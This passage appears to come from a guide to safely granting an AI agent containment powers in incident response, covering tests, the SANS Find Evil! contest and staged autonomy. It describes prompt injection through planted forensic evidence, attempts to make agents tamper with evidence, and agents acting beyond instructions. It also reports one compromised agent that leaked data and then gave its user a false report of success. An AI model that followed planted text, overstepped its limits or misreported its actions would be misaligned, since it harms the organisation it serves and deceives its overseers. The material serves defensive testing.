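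The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls. Actions caused by prompt injection do not count, because an adversary instructed them. If the model isolates 30 computers, the company must check whether the model had read planted text to tell which kind of incident it has. The agencies also define near-misses, which came close to causing damage but did not. A log that omits refused requests would miss many of these.

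The practices recommend that organisations monitor for unexpected activity, validate and secure the monitors, and collect, retain and analyse evidence. They also recommend routing any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. They do not specify a log format, and more detailed guidance may take a while. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work, along with an update of NIST's general incident-response guidance.

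*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. It also reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress that the volume of telemetry had led leading developers to rely almost entirely on AI monitors. The company in the running example, though, can have a person review every action that changes a computer, because there should be only a few a day.

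To cut off access, the practices call for a written policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, software that enforces the policy automatically, and a way to block or terminate an agent quickly. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA also wants organisations to authorise containment in advance for when an attacker's AI agent breaks in. The company should also decide in advance who may cut off its own model, and let the person on call do it without asking a manager.

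The document lists evidence collection before shutdown, and Hale (2026) summarises the two as consecutive steps in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*. Following that order literally could leave a misbehaving agent running while someone copies files. A log the agent cannot alter removes most of the conflict between preserving evidence and stopping the agent, because the logged evidence is already safe. The responder can first remove the permissions of the model's keys to stop new actions, then save whatever remains in the application's memory, and then end the session. Commands already sent to endpoints may still be running, so the responder also has to cancel those.

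A good log can also limit how much has to be shut down. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that cannot see the basis for an AI system's decisions may not understand how far an incident extends, and may suspend far more than necessary. If the company can trace three mistaken isolations to one planted log entry, it can reconnect those computers and block the source of the entry while its other investigations continue.

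Under the practices, the organisation should verify and strengthen containment before the model regains access. Johnson reports that the practices also include having executives take part in decisions to pause or restart, once they know the risks. The company would therefore need to find and close the route the model used, issue new keys, and have a named executive record the decision to restart.

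## Testing the safeguards and widening access in steps

An executive who signs that decision, or who grants access for the first time, needs evidence that the safeguards work on the company's own systems. Design documents can't provide it because they don't show overlooked routes or shared keys. The company has to try to break the safeguards before the model works on a live incident, and then widen the model's access one step at a time.

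### Five tests and the results that stop the rollout

The order of the tests matters because a failure in an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, there is no reason to measure how carefully responders read isolation requests if the model can isolate computers without their approval.

In the first test, a tester uses the model's own credentials to attempt every operation the company has gated or removed, both through the MCP tools and directly on the forensic server. The tester should also reuse an old approval, change the target of a new one, and send two isolation requests at the same time. If the executing service doesn't check and update its count in a single step, it may check both requests against a count of zero and let both through. After each attempt, the tester checks the target computer itself, because a server can return an error after carrying out a command.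 A single success stops the rollout, however many other attempts failed, because it means a route is open.

The second test uses misleading evidence. The team makes two forensic copies of a test workstation with the same known intrusion and adds planted text to only one. The text should include false claims as well as instructions, and analysts should phrase their questions in several ways. The team also makes two copies of a healthy server and plants text in one to make it look compromised. Comparing the verdicts within each pair over several runs separates the effect of the planted text from the model's ordinary mistakes. The rollout stops if planted text causes any action outside the caps, or if the team closes a case that contains the intrusion despite its usual cross-checks. A wrong verdict from the model still counts as a pass for the procedure if the firewall's records reveal the error.

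For the third test, the team sends responders a wrong request during normal shifts, such as a request to isolate the payment server that cites records about WS-0417. The executing service discards any approval. Responders should know that these tests happen but not when, and the team should mix in correct requests, because otherwise a responder who refused everything would get a perfect score. The company should expect poor results at first, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. A reasonable limit is for responders to approve fewer than one in ten wrong requests to isolate a server. The model should not be able to request server isolation until responders meet that limit.

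The fourth test covers log failures and tampering. Testers disconnect the log store, fill it, edit an entry, delete the last entry, and crash the executing service between a command and its result. The rollout stops if the service changes a computer without first logging the plan, if comparing the log with the outside copy doesn't reveal an edit, or if nobody gets paged. The testers also confirm that responders can still isolate a computer by hand.

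The fifth test measures missed and false findings on cases the model has not seen. The company's own closed cases are best, if nobody used them to tune the system. Public training cases are weaker because the model may have read the answers in training. An examiner should write the answer key before the model starts, and some of the computers should be clean. The model's stated confidence cannot replace this test. *Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation* (2026), a SANS article in The Hacker News, compares a high-confidence output to a third grader insisting that the homework is finished.

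An acceptable error rate depends on what the model's verdict can trigger. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 cases, which they built by replaying 129 real incident patterns in cloud systems. The agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. Suppose the company's model did equally well on 20 hostile cases and 1,000 false alarms a year. It would miss about 0.6 hostile cases and treat 266 false alarms as attacks, so the share of its accusations that were correct would be

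19.4 ÷ (19.4 + 266) ≈ 7%

At the costs used earlier, isolating a workstation immediately makes sense if more than 0.25% of alerts are real, while isolating the payment server immediately makes sense only if more than 60% are. A test result between these thresholds would therefore support letting the model isolate workstations but not the payment server. The company can also compare missed attacks, and stop the rollout if a team of analysts with the model misses more than a team without it.

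### Checking that the test works

A faulty test can greatly misstate how often attacks succeed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a reported attack success rate of 62.8% against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Some of the planted text had never reached the model, and the scoring was wrong. In the corrected test, the planted text reached the model in 41 of 43 attacks, and the model followed it in none.

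Here the faults made the model look worse than it was. A test can also wrongly report zero successful attacks because the planted text never reached the model, which is more dangerous for a company deciding whether to grant access. Testers should therefore check the log to confirm that the model received the text. They should also repeat each forbidden operation on a test computer with an administrator's key. If the operation fails there too, the model's failure is not evidence that its permissions blocked the operation.

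The same paper measures whether a compromised agent tells its user about the attack. Only one attack succeeded in its tests of stronger models. In that case, the agent leaked the data but reported only that its ordinary task had gone well. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to score the tests from server records rather than from the agent's report.

### The Find Evil! contest

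Few companies have the staff to attack dozens of designs, but in 2026 SANS, a security training organisation, arranged for practitioners to do so. Its Find Evil! contest asked entrants to improve Protocol SIFT, the experimental framework that could analyse a disk in under 15 minutes. SANS Institute (2026) acknowledged at the launch that the framework "hallucinates more than the team would like".

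The contest drew 4,413 registrations and 291 submissions, of which 123 met the entry requirements and became finalists. *The Speed Problem*, the contest's rules page, required every entry to include execution logs and an accuracy report listing false positives, missed evidence and invented claims. Judges also considered whether an entry's guardrails were in its architecture or only in its prompts, and whether anyone had tried to bypass them.

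Ninety practising incident responders carried out 1,775 evaluations, or about 14 per finalist. SANS Institute describes three rounds of judging, the first of which ran the entries on real case data. The judges then tried to make the agents alter the evidence, reach files outside the permitted folders and run commands hidden in tool inputs. Before naming the winners, they reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen and traced findings back to the raw files. There was no accepted way to grade an autonomous investigation, so the judges devised their own checks, and SANS Institute notes that several wrote software to do this. These checks probably exposed more faults than a fixed checklist would have, but they make the entries' results harder to compare.

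SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) announced the results on 27 August. All five winners are open source.

| Entry | Design | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Mulder (first) | 145 typed tools and no shell; one of its five phases looks for evidence against the main explanation | Found 119 of 143 signs of compromise in one judge's test |
| TRUDI (second) | More than 250 tools behind at least 15 checks on the server | Found that planted details in its briefing were false, in a case with eight computers |
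| Camel (third) | The model writes short forensic programs, which run in a sandbox | Traced findings to the exact command behind them |
| FindEvil (fourth) | 45 typed tools for Linux evidence; software inspects the agent's code to keep it read-only | Found 98.6% of 552 test attacks |
| Protocol SIFT++ (fifth) | A second agent, the "Skeptic", reruns tools to try to disprove findings | Refused 14 of 14 attempts to destroy evidence; made no errors on one case with a public answer key |

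The judge's test of Mulder is valuable because he chose the disk image himself. Mulder found 83% of the signs of compromise and missed 24. The judge's published comment does not mention false findings, but the developer has measured them on another case. PyPI's *mulder*, the project's page in a directory of Python software, reports results for a NIST training case with 20 known facts. In the median of three runs with Claude Opus 4.6, Mulder found evidence related to 95% of the facts but stated only 45% of them exactly. Its false-positive rate, counting claims that the answer key contradicted, was 10%.

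These errors occurred despite one of the contest's best guardrails. Mulder's server rejects any finding that cites a tool call missing from its log, so the model cannot invent a citation. It can still misread the output of a real tool call, so an examiner has to open the cited record and check that it supports the claim.

The winning designs also need adapting before a company uses them. Mulder can run in a Docker container, which normally isolates a program from the host computer, but its instructions start the container in a privileged mode that removes much of that isolation. The model has no shell, but a malicious evidence file that exploited one of the forensic tools might gain access to the host. Mulder should therefore run on a disposable machine. Camel's model writes code, so it can combine tools in ways that a fixed list doesn't allow, but the company then depends on the sandbox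 to contain that code.

### Whether guardrails are a solved problem

SANS Institute reports that nearly every serious entry enforced read-only access in its architecture, and calls this "a solved-problem milestone for the field". The contest supports a narrower but still useful claim, that a small team can stop an agent from altering collected evidence under most of the attacks practitioners try. Mulder's builder had no security background, so a company's own engineers could probably build similar protection with typed tools, read-only evidence and no shell.

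The problem is not fully solved even for collected evidence. According to SANS's announcement, almost every finalist blocked attempts to alter evidence, which implies that at least one did not. FindEvil's team found two flaws in its own guardrails during development and published the fixes. SANS reports that entries that documented their failures scored better than those that claimed perfection.

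The larger problem is that the contest centred on evidence already collected. The rules allowed entries to connect to remote endpoints but did not require it, and none of the six judging criteria covered containment. The winners reported results on analysis and protecting evidence. A read-only design prevents tampering by removing the ability to change anything, but an agent that isolates computers needs that ability, and it can isolate the wrong server even if it passes every tampering test.

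*OpenSec* (2026) tested this skill by running four leading models through 40 simulated incidents each, some with planted instructions. Whenever the models took containment actions, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also acted when they should have held back. *OpenSec* concludes that the gap "is in restraint, not detection". The models are probably out of date by now, but the measures are still useful for the company's own tests. They include how often the agent looked up trusted evidence about a computer before acting on that computer, and how many wrong containment actions it took for each correct one.

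SANS advises buyers to ask a vendor for the results of attacks on its agent, for a log in which the agent retracted a finding, and for proof that an outsider can reproduce its results. A company that plans to let the agent carry out containment should also ask how often the agent isolated the wrong computer when someone planted evidence to make it do so.

### How much a clean result proves

Protocol SIFT++ refused all 14 attempts to destroy evidence, but 14 attempts cannot show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, known as the 95% upper limit:

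p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean result | Trials (n) | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol SIFT++ refusing to destroy evidence | 14 | 19% |
| Nakajima's attack on one model with the structured request | 50 | 5.8% |
| Trajectory Labs' attacks on one of the newest Claude models | 720 | 0.4% |

The limit is roughly 3 divided by n once n is large. To show that responders approve fewer than one in ten wrong requests, the company would need to see them refuse 29 in a row. With the earlier figures, relying on an instruction to prevent code execution on all endpoints would be cheaper than enforcement only if attacks succeeded in fewer than 0.06% of hostile cases. Showing this would take about 5,000 independent trials without a failure, and few companies could run that many. Enforcement is therefore the better choice even if the instruction has not failed a test so far.

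The true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because real trials are rarely independent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario always turned out the same way, there would be only 72 independent results and the upper limit would be 4.1%. The correct upper limit is between 0.4% and 4.1%, depending on how much the runs varied. The 794 cases in SIR-Bench are not fully independent either, because they come from 129 patterns.

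Repeating a test adds even less for ordinary code. A server that rejects a deletion request once will normally reject the same request a thousand times, so trying 14 different attacks is more informative than repeating one attack 1,000 times.

The formula also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but an intruder will look for one the testers missed. In the Google DeepMind experiment, more trials of the weaker attacks would have lowered the calculated limit without making the model safer against the stronger ones. The company should tell its testers how the safeguards work and let them revise their attacks after each failure.

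### From forensic copies to capped containment

The company should begin with forensic copies, where a mistake cannot take a computer offline. The model first works on closed cases, then on current ones while an examiner reaches a separate conclusion. It can also record which computers it would isolate and when, although it has no tool for isolating them. The company can compare these proposals with the responders' decisions to gather evidence, at little risk, about how well the model would handle containment.

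A model's good record in one kind of work does not automatically justify giving it access for another. SANS publishes separate AI frameworks for forensics and incident response because, as The Hacker News explains, responders can accept less checking to work faster, while forensic examiners have to validate every source file. A model may be good enough to suggest which computer to examine next but not to support a statement in court.

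The second stage adds live queries. The company starts with a few test computers, continues with suspect workstations, and only then allows the limited searches across all 2,000 endpoints. Each stage uses new credentials, so testers have to repeat the first test every time. They should also measure the load on the endpoints and the network. The rollout stops if a query reaches a computer outside its permitted scope, exceeds its limits, or changes anything beyond leaving the expected traces.

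Some companies should stay at this stage. The model can already find affected computers in minutes, and a company with responders on call day and night may gain little by letting it isolate those computers.

The third stage is containment under the caps described earlier. A responder approves every isolation at first, and the model may later isolate one workstation per incident without approval. There will be little evidence to support that change. If the model requests five isolations in a quarter and all are correct, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is still 45%. Recorded proposals from the earlier stages and some staged intrusions can add to the sample, but the main reason to accept the risk is that the caps limit the damage from a mistake. No cap can do the same for a mistaken isolation of the payment server, so no realistic number of correct workstation isolations would justify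 letting the model isolate that server without approval.

### Recording the grant

The company needs a record of each grant of access, because otherwise someone has to reconstruct it later from software settings and memory. Security specialist Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix provides one row for each workflow in which an AI mistake could be harmful or hard to reverse.

In his summary for SANS Institute, Zeltser divides an agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and gives each its own level of autonomy. At the Manual level a person does all the work, and at Advisory the AI only recommends. At Supervised the AI acts after a person approves each action. At Conditional it acts by itself within set limits, and at Independent a person reviews its actions afterwards. Zeltser considers the move from Supervised to Conditional the biggest increase in authority,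 because a person no longer approves each action.

Isolating a computer counts as writing. The company's entry for this action could be:

| Decision | Entry for isolating a workstation |
|---|---|
| Autonomy level | Conditional: one workstation per incident and three per day, for up to 12 hours; no servers or computers on the critical list |
| Accountable person | The head of incident response, by name and title |
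| Gate | The on-call responder receives a page and can release the workstation; a further workstation or any server needs approval first |
| Remaining risk | An intruder could plant evidence against healthy workstations or use up the daily allowance; the caps limit the damage, and the service pages a responder when the model reaches one |
| Reopening and expiry | A new model version, a new tool, a changed permission, a serious error or two false isolations in a quarter; the grant expires after three months |

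The table is only a policy, so the executing service has to enforce the caps and the expiry date. When the grant expires, the service should return the action to Supervised and require approval until the accountable person renews the grant. The expiry date is meant to make that person look at the model's recent isolations before renewing.

### What reopens a grant

The company should review the access grant whenever the model version changes, because earlier test results apply only to the old version. Results on Mulder's project page show how much the model can matter. With the same evidence, prompts and tools, Claude Opus 4.6 found evidence related to 95% of the facts and stated 45% exactly, while the open-weight model GLM-5 found evidence related to 75% and stated 20% exactly. The company should pin the exact version in its software and treat any other version as untested. This includes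 the fallback model, which needs its own test results and its own row in the matrix before an incident.

The model's access should also be reviewed again whenever someone adds a tool or rewrites a tool's description. This includes tools that only read data, because a tool that fetches web pages can send a password out. Each time, testers should repeat the first two tests and check the outbound connections.

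The model's access can change without anyone editing its account. If an administrator marks another Velociraptor artifact as "basic", the model can immediately launch it with its existing key. Every night, a program outside the model's control should compare the key's permissions and the list of basic artifacts with the approved versions, and suspend the key if either differs.

If the model makes a serious error, such as isolating a server without approval or leading the team to close the case on a real intrusion, the company should suspend the model's access before investigating. If an enforced safeguard failed, the company has to close the gap and repeat the whole first test, because the same gap may affect other operations. If the model misjudged the evidence, the team should add the case to its test set. Once the fix has been in place for a while, that case no longer counts as unseen,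 so the team also needs new cases.
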